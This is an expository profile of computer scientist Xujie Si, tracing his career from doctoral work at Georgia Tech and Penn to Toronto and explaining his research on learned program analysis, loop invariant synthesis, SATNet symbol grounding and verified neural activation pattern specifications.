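# Xujie Si: career and research, from program analysis at Penn to neurosymbolic AI at Toronto

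## Career, collaborators and research group

Xujie Si is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Toronto. His research combines machine learning with programming languages and formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical logic to establish what a system does. On his university homepage, he writes that his group wants to know how to design AI systems "that are truly reliable". The two approaches he gives are interpreting what happens inside a system and validating its behaviour or outputs independently of its internals.

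The group's approach depends partly on money. Researchers can extract certificates from a small neural network. A certificate is checkable evidence, attached to a prediction, that the prediction has some stated property, such as staying the same when the input changes slightly. Si argues that an academic lab cannot afford to train or even host a large language model, and so cannot extract certificates from one in the same way. His argument leaves open whether a richer lab could. Because of this limit, the group checks a language model's output by translating it into a formal language that a machine can verify. A third line of work, older than the other two, applies machine learning to the analysis of ordinary programs and has recently grown to include benchmarks for AI agents.

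### Basic terms

A program that splits a restaurant bill is enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

A *formal specification* is a precise mathematical statement of what a system should do. For the bill splitter, it could require that, given a total in whole cents and at least one diner, the shares add up to exactly the total and no two differ by more than a cent. *Formal verification* means proving, with machine-checked logic, that the system meets its specification. The proof covers every bill and every number of diners, not just the cases someone has tested.

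Such proofs rely heavily on a *solver*, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical constraints and, if so, returns them. An engineer can describe the bill splitter's code to a solver and ask for a bill on which the shares don't add up to the total. If the code simply divides and rounds to the nearest cent, the solver might return $10.00 and three diners, since three shares of $3.33 make $9.99. If the solver establishes that no such bill exists, the code meets that part of the specification. SAT solvers handle constraints over true-or-false variables, and SMT solvers add arithmetic and other kinds of data. MaxSAT solvers look for the best compromise when the constraints cannot all hold at once.

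*Static analysis* finds properties or bugs of a program from its code, without running it. For example, a static analyser might warn that a bill-splitting app divides by zero when someone enters no diners. The warning would be a false alarm if another part of the app already rejects that entry. False alarms are a persistent problem because no algorithm can settle every such question for every program, so analysers approximate and often warn about code that may be correct. *Program synthesis* generates a program automatically from examples or a specification. A user could supply a few bills with the correct shares, and the synthesiser would search for code that reproduces them. A *neurosymbolic* system combines neural networks with explicit logical rules or solvers. In a neurosymbolic bill splitter, a neural network might read the total from a photograph of the receipt, and fixed rules would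 then divide it.

The specification above doesn't cover who ordered the lobster, so a program verified against it will still charge everyone the same. A proof that the program meets the specification can't establish whether the specification was the right one to write. Si faces this difficulty in both halves of his current research. He asks what correctness means for neural networks, and in his work on language models he calls ensuring that a formal translation reflects what the original author intended a central open problem.

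### Education and posts

According to his CV, Si earned a bachelor's degree in software engineering, with honours, at Nankai University in Tianjin in 2011, and a master's in electrical engineering and computer science at Vanderbilt University in Nashville in August 2014. His adviser at Vanderbilt was Yuan Xue. His earliest listed paper, written with Xue and Xiaowei Li, is about automatically detecting access-control flaws in web applications without their source code. He was a world finalist in the International Collegiate Programming Contest in 2014. He was a software engineering intern at Google in Seattle in 2014 and in Mountain View in 2015.

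Si began his doctorate at Georgia Tech and finished it at the University of Pennsylvania. His adviser was Mayur Naik, a specialist in program analysis who moved from Georgia Tech to Penn in August 2016. Naik's CV lists Si as his doctoral student from 2014 to 2020. Si worked as a teaching assistant at Georgia Tech in 2015 and 2016 and later followed Naik to Penn, though the date of his move is unclear. *Maximum Satisfiability in Software Analysis* (Naik, 2017), the slides for a conference tutorial that summer, still lists Si at Georgia Tech and Naik at Penn. By that autumn, Si was assisting on a Penn course.

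*Learning-Aided Program Synthesis and Verification* (Si, 2020), his dissertation, asks whether a machine can learn to reason about programs and get better at it over time. Large companies already relied on tools for this kind of reasoning. Microsoft used one to check Windows device drivers, and Amazon used another to verify the boot code in its data centres. But experts had to design new rules and heuristics for each project, and most programmers had no such experts available. The dissertation presents two systems that learn parts of this work. Difflog learns logical rules, and Code2Inv learns to find the statements about loops that proofs of programs need. Si received the degree in August 2020. His committee included Rajeev Alur, Osbert Bastani and Steve Zdancewic of Penn, and Le Song of Georgia Tech.

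Si received several honors as a student. His 2016 paper on finding misused programming interfaces was a finalist for the CSAW Best Applied Research Paper award. In 2019, a paper he wrote with Kihong Heo, Mukund Raghothaman and Naik won a Distinguished Paper Award at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages. He was also a finalist for a Facebook fellowship that year. According to his former McGill University homepage, he spent the summer of 2019 as a research scientist intern with Pushmeet Kohli's Robust AI team at DeepMind in London.

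In January 2021 Si became an assistant professor at McGill University in Montreal and joined Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He moved to the University of Toronto in January 2023. He remains an affiliate member of Mila and is a faculty affiliate of the Vector Institute, its counterpart in Toronto. From 2021 to 2025 he held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research position under the country's national AI strategy. His homepage and current Mila profile both give 2025 as the chair's final year, though some older biographies still list it as current.

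One of those older biographies, CIFAR's *Xujie Si*, records his aims from around the time of the appointment. It lists AI for programming first. He wanted to open programming to people who don't do it for a living and to help professionals write secure software with less effort. His second aim was to use formal methods to make AI more interpretable and robust. His current homepage reverses the order, with reliable AI as the headline and program analysis, which he calls his roots, as the last of three themes.

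Si's recent funding has followed his newer research emphasis. In July 2025 he received a Connaught New Researcher Award, a University of Toronto grant for early-career faculty. In November 2025 a joint Canadian and French programme funded ProML, his project with Caterina Urban on machine-learning models that carry their own proofs. In September 2026 the AI for Math Fund backed the group's work on checking formal translations of mathematics. The group announced ten papers at four machine-learning and language-modelling conferences between January and September 2026. In his talks, biographies and research statements, Si discusses technical reliability but not AI regulation or catastrophic risk.

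### Collaborators

Two sets of colleagues shaped the doctoral work, with Naik as the link between them.

Si worked with Xin Zhang, Heo and Raghothaman on combining logic with probability. Zhang, a more senior student of Naik's who finished in 2017, now teaches at Peking University. He and Si worked on MaxSAT solvers and used them in static analysis, recasting an analyser's hard rules as a probabilistic model. When a programmer marks one warning as false, the model's estimate of related warnings changes, and an occasional mistake does not ruin the result. Heo and Raghothaman were postdoctoral researchers in Naik's group from 2017 to 2019. Their work with Si led to the PLDI prize paper, which applied Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities on new evidence, to continuous reasoning about programs. Raghothaman and Si also shared first authorship of a 2019 paper on learning programs in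 Datalog, a simple logic programming language of if-then rules that researchers often use to write static analyses. Heo is now at KAIST in South Korea and Raghothaman is at the University of Southern California.

Le Song and Hanjun Dai worked with Si on deep learning. Dai was joint first author of the 2018 paper that introduced the method behind Code2Inv, and Song was a co-author. Both also worked on a 2020 follow-up paper about the tool and on a 2019 study of whether a neural network can apply what it learns from one synthesis task to another. Naik and Song had a $900,000 National Science Foundation grant, starting in September 2018, for work on the overlap between program synthesis and neural networks that learn from graphs. Si continued to work with Naik and Song after leaving Penn, and in 2021 they and others published Scallop, a neurosymbolic system that combines neural networks with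 probabilistic logical rules.

At McGill, Si began working with new collaborators. In 2021 he wrote a paper with Nham Le and Arie Gurfinkel, a verification researcher at the University of Waterloo, on using data to improve one step of an existing verification method. Si's commentary on the paper reads as a partial correction to his thesis work. He calls it impractical to replace classic methods with end-to-end learning, because the results are hard to interpret and the systems are hard to train and need too much data. He argues that learning should instead be a component of the classic tools, so that the system doesn't have to learn everything from scratch. His dissertation had already placed its learning systems inside a standard synthesis framework, so this was a change of degree, but most of his later work is closer to the view in the commentary.

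Si worked with David Rolnick on a 2021 paper about symbol grounding, the problem of getting a network to match patches of pixels to symbols, such as digits, without labels for the patches. He also worked with Brigitte Pientka, a programming-languages researcher at McGill, on a smaller line of research into how students learn functional programming and what causes their type errors.

Since moving to Toronto, Si has worked with Kaiyu Yang on mathematical reasoning. They are co-authors of a 2024 survey of deep learning for theorem proving and of a 2025 system that proves olympiad inequalities by giving some steps to a language model and others to symbolic methods. Fan Long and Gennady Pekhimenko, both at Toronto, worked with Si on TypyBench, a test of how well language models infer data types in Python code. Long is also a co-author of CuTeGen, which uses language models to write and tune fast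 programs for graphics processors. Bastani, who was on Si's dissertation committee, co-authored a 2026 position paper with him about translating whole mathematical theories into formal language.

### Students

Sever Topan began a master's at McGill under Si in September 2020 and was first author of the symbol-grounding paper. He graduated in May 2022 and joined NVIDIA's Autonomous Vehicle Research Group.

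Chuqin (Allen) Geng and Zhaoyu Li both started doctorates with Si at McGill in September 2021, and much of the group's later work came from one or the other. Geng's early papers, written with Pientka, were about novice programmers. He then worked on learning specifications from trained neural networks and on logical rules that explain the decisions of graph neural networks. Li began with neural methods for satisfiability, including the harder problem of counting the solutions to a set of constraints. He later worked on theorem proving and on PyEuclid, a formal plane geometry system written in Python.

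Si and Jin Guo of McGill jointly supervised Breandan Considine, who started in June 2021. Considine works on syntax repair, the automatic correction of code that violates its programming language's grammar, and presented this work at the SPLASH conference's doctoral symposium in 2023, according to researchr's *Breandan Considine*.

Yuhe (Sissi) Jiang came to Toronto after a bachelor's degree at McGill and moved from the master's programme to a doctorate under Si in January 2025. She lists vision-language reasoning, formal verification and explainability among her interests on her University of Toronto page. She has worked with Geng on extracting logical rules from vision models and graph networks.

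Si also announces papers by Honghua Dong, Youyuan Zhang and Tara Saba in his group's news, but does not say there whether he supervises them. Dong graduated from Tsinghua University in 2019 and then interned at the Vector Institute under Jimmy Ba, according to an early homepage of Dong's. He has since worked on TypyBench, a language for programming with prompts, and τ²-Bench, a conversational-agent benchmark that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used. Zhang's papers range from image generation to DreamProver, an agent that builds a library of reusable lemmas as it proves theorems. Saba works on code generation, including CuTeGen. Shared authorship alone does not reliably show who supervises whom. For example, Jialiang Sun, a co-author of both DreamProver and the theorem-proving survey, reports being a doctoral student of Kuldeep Meel.

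## Learning to analyse and verify programs

Si's doctoral work began with false alarms in static analysis. They arise because the questions an analyser has to answer about programs are in general undecidable (no algorithm can answer them all), so an analyser designed to miss no errors has to report any it can't rule out.

*Effective Interactive Resolution of Static Analysis Alarms* (Zhang, Grigore and colleagues, 2017), which Si co-wrote, gives an example from the Apache FTP server, a file-transfer program written in Java. The example concerns data races, in which two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them changes it. A simplified analysis reports 13 possible races in an extract from the server, but only four are real. The nine false alarms all come from three lines that set up a new object. The analysis treats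 the object as shared from the start because other threads can reach it later.

Experts also have to write the analyser's rules by hand. One rule here is that two instructions may race if both access shared memory, both can access the same location, different threads can run them at the same time, and no common lock protects them. The full analysis has 30 rules.

### Learning from users, other code and examples

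Designers often suppress false alarms with shortcuts, such as ignoring all the code that sets up new objects. That would remove the nine false alarms in the FTP server, but it could hide a real race in another program. Zhang and colleagues' tool, Ursa, turns the shortcut into questions for the programmer. It might ask whether line 47 touches memory that other threads can reach, and an answer of no would remove five alarms. Ursa uses integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose the questions that should remove the most alarms for the least effort.

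On eight Java programs of 41,000 to 194,000 lines, Ursa removed 74% of the false alarms on average, or about 12 per question. The share varied widely and was only 18% for one web crawler, because few of its alarms had a common cause. To test the effect of wrong answers, Zhang and colleagues flipped some answers at random on the full FTP server. With one answer in ten wrong, Ursa still removed 85% of the false alarms, against 87% with perfect answers, but it also removed about 5% of the real ones. Real mistakes would probably do more harm than random ones, because a programmer who misunderstands how a program shares memory is likely to get several related questions wrong.

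Ursa treats each answer as settled, whereas later work in Naik's group used the probabilistic models mentioned earlier. *User-Guided Program Reasoning using Bayesian Inference*, by Raghothaman, Kulkarni and colleagues, used such a model to give every alarm a confidence value. Si's prize-winning paper with Heo, Raghothaman and Naik, *Continuously reasoning about programs using differential Bayesian inference* (2019), extended the idea to programs that are constantly revised. Their system, Drake, ranks alarms by how likely they are to be relevant to the latest change. On ten C programs, a programmer working down Drake's list would find every real bug after checking an average of 30 alarms per program. The same ranking without the comparison between versions required 85 alarms. A cruder comparison of the two versions' alarms required 118 and missed four of the 26 bugs.

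All of these tools still depend on someone knowing the rules, but often nobody has written down the rules for using an API, the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. *APISan* (Yun, Min and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Si's time at Georgia Tech, infers them from existing code. It treats the most common way of using a function as probably correct and reports the exceptions. In the encryption library OpenSSL, for example, it found a function that reserved memory for making a key but returned without releasing it if a later step failed. Other code that called the same functions did release it.

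To handle enormous programs, APISan examines one function at a time and follows each loop only once. This makes it somewhat less accurate, but it let Yun and colleagues analyse 92 million lines of code, including the Linux kernel. They found 76 previously unknown bugs and submitted patches for all of them. Developers had confirmed 69 by publication. APISan can't catch a mistake that most programmers make. An unusual call may also be correct, so APISan produces a ranked list of possible bugs for a person to check.

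Difflog, one of the two systems in Si's dissertation, learns an analyser's logical rules, which are written in Datalog. *Synthesizing Datalog Programs Using Numerical Relaxation* (Si, Raghothaman and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a family tree. The user lists who is whose parent and labels a few pairs of people as belonging to the same generation or not. Two rules are enough to define the relation: two people are in the same generation if they have a child in common, or if they have children who are in the same generation. Difflog has to find such rules among 188 candidates. There are 2^188 possible selections, too many to try one by one.

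Difflog therefore gives each candidate a weight between 0 and 1, as if a rule could be partly in the program. The value of a conclusion is the product of the weights of the rules used to reach it. If the two correct rules have weights of 0.8 and 0.6, a pair that needs only the first gets 0.8 and a pair that needs each rule once gets 0.48. If a conclusion can be reached in several ways, Difflog uses the highest value. These values change smoothly with the weights, so Difflog can calculate how to adjust each weight to bring the wanted pairs closer to 1 and the unwanted pairs closer to 0. It uses Newton's method, a way of solving equations step by step, with occasional random moves to escape dead ends. Once the wanted and unwanted pairs no longer depend on any of the same rules, Difflog keeps the rules behind the wanted pairs as an ordinary Datalog program and checks it against the examples.

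Difflog was faster than ALPS, an earlier synthesiser by Si and others, on 19 of 20 non-trivial problems. ALPS took 47 minutes to find one program analysis that Difflog found in a second. On the other problem, a database query, Difflog took 875 seconds and ALPS took 11. The comparison somewhat favours Difflog, because Si and colleagues ran 32 copies of it from different random starting points and counted the first to finish. The median copy was still faster than ALPS on six of the ten program-analysis problems.

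### Loop invariants

Rules that fit every labelled example can still be wrong on other cases. Code2Inv, the other system in the dissertation, is for proofs that cover every input. Loops are the main obstacle to such proofs, because the number of passes may depend on the input and have no upper limit. A proof can overcome this obstacle with a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it.

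Si, Dai and colleagues, in *Learning Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2018, use this short program, in which y can start as any integer:

```
x = -50
while x < 0:
    x = x + y
    y = y + 1
assert y > 0
```

The last line is the specification, which requires y to be positive when the loop ends. If y starts at −2, x first falls to −53, then climbs, and the loop stops after 13 passes with x at 2 and y at 11. The assertion holds, but this run tests only one of infinitely many starting values of y.

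To prove the assertion for all of them, an invariant I must meet three conditions. Here P is what is known before the loop, B is the loop's condition, S is its body and Q is the assertion.

1. **Start:** P implies I.
2. **Each pass:** if I and B are true before S runs, I is true afterwards.
3. **End:** I together with "not B" implies Q.

The invariant for this program is "x is negative or y is positive". It is true at the start, whatever y is, because x is −50. For the second condition, suppose x is negative and the loop makes another pass. If y is zero or more, adding 1 makes it positive. If y is negative, the new x is the sum of two negative numbers, so it is also negative. Either way, the invariant still holds. When the loop ends, x is no longer negative, so y must be positive, which is the assertion.

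The correct invariant is "x is negative or y is positive", and neither half is enough on its own. If "y is positive" is true before a pass, it stays true afterwards, and it proves the assertion, but it may be false at the start. "x is negative" is true at the start but becomes false on the pass that ends the loop.

The proof shows that y is positive if the loop ends, but it doesn't show that the loop ends. It also treats integers as unbounded. In C with 32-bit integers, a starting y of minus two billion would push x out of range on the second pass.

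### How Code2Inv searches

Checking a proposed invariant is fairly routine for a solver such as Microsoft's Z3, but finding one is undecidable in general. Older tools searched through fixed templates or relied on features designed by experts. Si and colleagues wanted a neural network to learn to propose invariants.

Code2Inv first turns the program into a graph. The nodes are pieces of code, such as variables, constants and operators, and the edges record the code's syntactic structure, which statement can follow which, and where the same variable reappears. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and updates it 20 times using the lists of neighbouring nodes, so that a variable's numbers also reflect the code around it. These lists serve as a memory of the program.

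A second part of the network builds the invariant one comparison at a time. At each step it uses a summary of its output so far to give some parts of the memory more weight than others, a technique called attention. It then generates a comparison such as "x < 4" and attaches it with "and" or "or". A grammar keeps the result well formed, and the invariant has to include every variable in the assertion.

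Code2Inv has no correct invariants to train on, because finding them is the problem it is meant to solve. It therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a system makes guesses and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. But almost every guess is wrong, so if only correct invariants were rewarded, the reward would nearly always be zero and the network would have little to learn from.

The solution is to give partial credit. When Z3 rejects a guess, it returns a *counterexample*, a set of values for which one of the three conditions fails. For the guess "y is positive", it could return a starting point with x at −50 and y at −2. Code2Inv keeps these counterexamples and scores each later guess by how many of them it handles correctly:

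reward = share passed (start) + share passed (each pass) + share passed (end)

The maximum is 3, and Code2Inv calls Z3 only when a guess reaches it. If Z3 finds a new counterexample, Code2Inv adds it to the collection and recalculates the reward, giving credit for the later conditions only if the guess passes every counterexample to the earlier ones. Code2Inv also gives small rewards along the way for comparisons that pass quick checks, and penalises useless ones such as "x = x".

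The network can't cause a false proof, because it only proposes candidates, and Code2Inv accepts one only after Z3 has established all three conditions for every possible value of the variables. A bad guess wastes time, and if the network never improves, the program stays unproved. The user has to trust Z3, the translation of the program into logic, and the assertion, but not the network. Code2Inv takes the assertion as given, whereas VerifyThisBench, a recent benchmark from Si's group, evaluates code, specifications and proofs together.

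### Results

Si and colleagues tested Code2Inv on 133 small C programs, each with one loop, from earlier papers and a 2017 synthesis competition. Code2Inv solved 106 of them, with no earlier training. ICE-DT, which learns decision trees over hand-designed features, solved 100; LoopInvGen, which builds invariants from features it generates, solved 77; and C2I, which searches at random, solved 73. On the program with x at −50, Code2Inv needed 26 calls to Z3, while LoopInvGen made 1,119 and then crashed.

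The counterexamples account for much of this. Without them, Code2Inv solved 94 programs and needed up to 147,000 calls to Z3, while the full version needed at most 276. Replacing the graph with a plain sequence of code symbols cut the number solved to 93.

Code2Inv's lead over ICE-DT is less clear than it appears from the totals. Code2Inv solved 19 programs that ICE-DT couldn't, but going by the totals, ICE-DT solved 13 that Code2Inv couldn't. Code2Inv also had up to 12 hours per program, and under the competition's one-hour limit it solved 92. A reviewer quoted on the NIPS 2018 review page for *Learning Loop Invariants for Program Verification* objected that calls to Z3 are not the same as running time and that ICE-DT needs less than five seconds for most of its benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that Code2Inv was not competitive on speed. The reviewer also noted that invariants about integers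 are not much use without invariants about data structures in memory.

Training on earlier programs was supposed to help with speed. In *Code2Inv*, Si, Naik and colleagues (2020) made 100 altered copies of each program, trained the network on 90 and tested it on the other ten. The trained network needed fewer calls to Z3 than an untrained one. But every test program closely resembled programs in the training set, so this is weak evidence that the network had learned anything general about loops.

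### From CLN2INV to language models

A team at Columbia University soon outperformed Code2Inv on its own benchmark with a system called CLN2INV. Like Difflog, CLN2INV replaces true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. It runs the program on sample inputs, records the values of the variables, and fits a formula to them. For example, if t counts down from 10 in ones while u counts up from 0 in twos, it can learn that 2t + u is always 20. Z3 then checks the result, as in Code2Inv.

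In *CLN2INV*, Ryan, Wong and colleagues (2019) found that nine of the 133 programs had no valid answer, because some permitted inputs make the assertion false. Their tool, also called CLN2INV, solved the other 124 in 1.1 seconds on average. In the same test, with a one-hour limit, LoopInvGen solved 104 and Code2Inv 90. CLN2INV still solved 91 with its learning switched off, using simple rules of thumb, so success on most of this benchmark is weak evidence that learning helps. Ryan and colleagues also wrote 12 harder problems. CLN2INV solved each in under 20 seconds, while the other two tools ran out of time.

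Most recent systems use a language model to generate the invariant. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes how their results have improved. In an early test on 106 C programs, GPT-3.5 found correct invariants for 50.5% with a basic prompt and up to 15 attempts, and for 84.9% with feedback from a verifier and other aids. A later system combined reasoning models with solvers and solved every problem in the Code2Inv benchmark.

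Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues compare their own system, VerIbmc, with several current systems in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026). VerIbmc runs open-weight models on a single local machine, while LaM4Inv, Clause2Inv and LORIS use commercial models. LORIS, described in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), gives the model feedback on individual mistakes in its reasoning. The table shows how many problems each system solved. The non-linear problems involve expressions such as products of variables, and the last column covers a subset of problems from a software-verification competition.

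| System | Code2Inv benchmark (133) | Non-linear (50) | Competition subset (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Inv | 110 | not applicable | 11 |
| LaM4Inv | 133 | 29 | 30 |
| Clause2Inv | 132 | 44 | 30 |
| LORIS | 131 | 45 | 39 |
| VerIbmc | 133 | 41 | 36 |

The scores of 133 are hard to reconcile with the nine invalid programs. A sound system can't prove a false assertion, so either the programs have changed since 2019 or the later counts include something other than proofs. The benchmark is also too easy to distinguish between current systems. It has been public for years, and Pirzada and colleagues warn that its programs may have been in the models' training data, though they didn't measure this. On a harder set of 154 competition problems, which include arrays, pointers and nested loops, VerIbmc's best configuration solved only 85.

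VerIbmc also uses guesses that are only partly right. For one program, a model proposed "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". The first part was wrong, but the checker proved the second, which was enough to complete the proof. The best configuration solved 431 of the 499 benchmark problems. Many did not need a language model. The checker alone could settle 114, and a simple search through comparisons between variables and constants found invariants for another 75.

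This mixture is close to what Si came to favour after Code2Inv, which was to add learning to the classic tools rather than replace them. On his University of Toronto page, he predicts that program-reasoning tools, and the SAT and SMT solvers they rely on, will gain learning components that keep improving. One of his reasons was that end-to-end learning needs a lot of data, but language models have since weakened it because they are already trained on huge amounts of code. VerIbmc's symbolic search and filtering raised the weakest model's total from 307 to 342, but the strongest model's only from 428 to 431, which is within the variation between runs. The strongest model hardly needed help with guessing, but it still needed a checker to identify the correct guesses.

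## Specifications and guarantees for neural networks

Code2Inv took its specification from the programmer, who could require in one line that a variable y be positive. Nobody can write the corresponding line for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. It would have to define a "1" in terms of pixel values, and someone who could write that definition would have little need for a network. Si has mainly responded by looking for a specification inside the trained network. His work on the problem started in 2021, though, with systems that use a network for the part nobody can specify and explicit rules for the rest.

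### Logic inside learning systems

His Scallop system applies probabilistic logical rules to a network's uncertain outputs. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and gives a probability of 0.9 that the first is a 3 and 0.8 that the second is a 5. If the two readings are independent, a rule for addition gives a probability of at least 0.72 that the sum is 8. Other pairs that sum to 8, such as 2 and 6, can raise that probability. On his University of Toronto page, Si says that the benefits are that people can interpret the predictions and that the system needs less data.

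In Scallop the programmer supplies the rules, whereas SATNet, which other researchers introduced in 2019, has to learn them. SATNet is an approximate MaxSAT solver built as a neural network layer, so ordinary training can adjust its logical constraints along with the rest of the network. Its best-known result was on visual Sudoku, in which each cell is an image of a handwritten digit, with a zero for a blank. SATNet's creators reported that it solved 63.2% of test puzzles without being given the rules, while conventional networks solved none.

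*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023) showed that this result depended on a leak. (The online copy dates from 2023, but Si was already responding to the criticism in 2021.) During training, the software compared SATNet's whole grid with the solution, including the cells filled in at the start. For those cells, the comparison gave the image-reading part of the network the correct digit for each picture. SATNet was therefore learning to read digits from labels first and Sudoku afterwards. When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the comparison, accuracy fell to 0%. Even with the leak, eight of their ten training runs failed completely.

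Without the leaked labels, the system has to learn what the pictures stand for and the rules that connect them at the same time. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, split the problem into steps. They first grouped the digit images by appearance, using a method that needs no labels and can reach 95% accuracy, and trained a small network to recognise the groups. The system can then tell that two pictures show the same digit, but not which digit it is.

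Sudoku's rules stay the same if the digits are relabeled, so SATNet can start learning the rules with arbitrary group names. The training data contains the correct digits for the cells that were blank. Topan and colleagues added a training objective that rewards SATNet when some one-to-one matching of groups to digits makes its answers agree with those cells. Once the matching was clear, they fixed it and trained the rest of the system as usual.

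This raised accuracy from 0% to 64.8% on a version of the task in which a leak is impossible. The paper calls this "full accuracy", meaning that it roughly matches the original SATNet. A classifier that reads 99.2% of digits correctly would get all of the roughly 36 given digits right in only about 75% of puzzles. The repair also needs symbols that a computer can sort by appearance before learning what they mean. Handwritten digits suit this well, but many real images would not.

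### Patterns of neurons

Neither system guarantees anything about the network that reads the pictures. Researchers who verify such networks usually start from a known image and its correct label. The specification requires the network to give that label to every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount, ε. These images form a "ball" around the original.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022; ICML 2023), which Si co-wrote, argues that such balls are too small to be useful. Its example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The largest ε for MNIST in a 2021 verification competition was 0.05, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), but any two real images of the same digit differ by much more. A network could therefore pass the test around every training image without the proofs covering any new image. Larger balls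 don't solve the problem, because they soon include images that the network misclassifies. For example, the network classifies an altered image as an 8 even though it is within 0.2 of a training image of a 1.

Two images of the digit 1 can differ greatly in their pixels and still have similar effects inside a neural network. Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs. It is *on* if the total is positive. Otherwise it is *off* and outputs zero. A *neural activation pattern* is a pair (A, D) of sets of neurons. An input follows the pattern if every neuron in A is on and every neuron in D is off. The other neurons can be on or off.

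To find the pattern for a class, Geng and colleagues run its training images through the network and count how often each neuron is on. They choose a threshold δ, above 0.5 and at most 1, and apply this rule:

- A neuron joins A if it is on for at least a share δ of the images.
- It joins D if it is on for at most a share 1 − δ.
- Otherwise it is free.

One of their examples is a six-neuron network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. The ten points in class 0 produce only two combinations:

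| Points | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | on | off | off | on | off | on |
| 2 | on | on | off | on | off | on |

With δ = 1, neurons 1, 4 and 6 are in A, and neurons 3 and 5 are in D. Neuron 2 varies, so it is free, and all ten points follow the pattern. With δ = 0.8, neuron 2 also goes into D because it is on for only 20% of the points, and the two points where it is on no longer follow the pattern. Lowering δ therefore makes a pattern stricter.

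### The proof and its coverage

So far the pattern only summarises the training data. To get a guarantee from it, Geng and colleagues use Marabou, a solver for neural networks. Marabou looks for an input that follows the pattern for 1 but scores at least as high for another digit. If it establishes that there is none, then for every input x that follows the pattern and every other digit j:

score of x for 1 > score of x for j

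This covers inputs that nobody has seen. As in Code2Inv, a guess from data becomes useful only once a solver has proved it. The pattern also makes the proof easier because it settles the state of many neurons in advance. Marabou normally has to consider both states of each neuron, and the number of combinations can double with every neuron added.

When δ is 0.99, 84% of the test images of a 1 (959 of 1,135) follow the pattern for that digit. Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that follows this pattern as a 1. The share is well below 99% because δ applies to each neuron separately. Each neuron's state can differ from the pattern on up to 1% of the training images, and an image has to match the pattern at hundreds of neurons.

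The paper's abstract gives the result as 84% of the data on MNIST, but that is the figure for one digit. Adding up the paper's counts for all ten digits gives 78%:

| δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

These are counts of matching images, and the main text reports a proof over a whole pattern only for the digit 1. For all ten digits, Geng and colleagues proved that no input can follow two digits' patterns at δ = 0.99. At δ = 1 the patterns are too loose to rule this out, and for any two of them, they could construct an input that followed both.

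They also combined patterns with balls, so the proof had to cover only images in the ball that follow the pattern. They took seven MNIST images for which the network was known to fail within the usual ball. With the pattern added, the proof succeeded for all seven at the usual ε of 0.05 and for six at 0.3.

The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. At ten times the usual ε, the proof succeeded for three of seven images. It ruled out only one wrong label per image and needed a strict pattern (δ = 0.9). On MNIST, fewer than 8% of test images follow their digit's pattern at that setting.

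### Smaller patterns

Every neuron in a pattern excludes some inputs, so removing a neuron can only make the pattern cover more. But the proof fails if the network gets any of the newly covered inputs wrong. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for *minimal* patterns, where removing any neuron would make the proof fail. A class can have several minimal patterns of different sizes.

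Their most thorough method, Coarsen, starts with the full pattern and frees one neuron at a time. If Marabou can still complete the proof, the neuron stays free; otherwise Coarsen returns it to the pattern. This takes one call to Marabou per neuron, or about 750 for an MNIST digit. StochCoarsen frees a random batch each time and needs only about 30 calls.

OptAdvPrune begins with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make the network give the wrong answer. If the pattern requires a neuron to be off but an adversarial example turns it on, that neuron may be what keeps the example out, so the method retains it. It frees the neurons that never differ in this way and calls Marabou only at the end.

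Geng and colleagues give these results for three digits, on a network with four layers of 256 neurons:

| Digit | Neurons in full pattern | Neurons after Coarsen | Test coverage before | Test coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

StochCoarsen reached about 93% or 94% for each digit. On a much smaller network that classifies breast tumours, Coarsen cut the two patterns from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32 and raised coverage from about 80% to about 95%.

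The MNIST gain is large, but its exact meaning is uncertain. The later paper gives a starting coverage of 70% for the digit 1 and doesn't explain why the 2022 paper gave 84% for the same δ. It also accepts a pattern as a specification if the proof covers either every input that follows the pattern or only those within a ball, and it doesn't say which kind of proof it used for MNIST. If the proofs covered only a ball, 98.6% is the share of images that follow the pattern, not the share with a proof. The patterns also may not be quite minimal, because Coarsen keeps a neuron whenever Marabou runs out of time.

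### A proved prediction and a true one

The proof for the digit 1 establishes the network's output, not whether the image shows a 1, because the pattern comes from the network's own behaviour. If the network has learned to classify some kind of smudge as a 1, the pattern may include the smudge, and Marabou will prove that the network always classifies it as a 1.

The 24 mismatches at δ = 0.99 show how this could happen. Each is a test image that follows the pattern for one digit but is labelled as another. Proving those patterns too would guarantee an answer that contradicts the label. The label may sometimes be wrong, and Geng and colleagues show images that look mislabelled and would also confuse people. But deciding whether the label or the network's answer is wrong requires a person or some other standard outside the network.

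An input that follows no pattern gets no guarantee, even if the network classifies it correctly. In the 2022 paper, 176 of the test images of the digit 1 got no guarantee for this reason. A cautious system could pass such images to a person, so the certificate can still be useful with incomplete coverage, though it saves less work.

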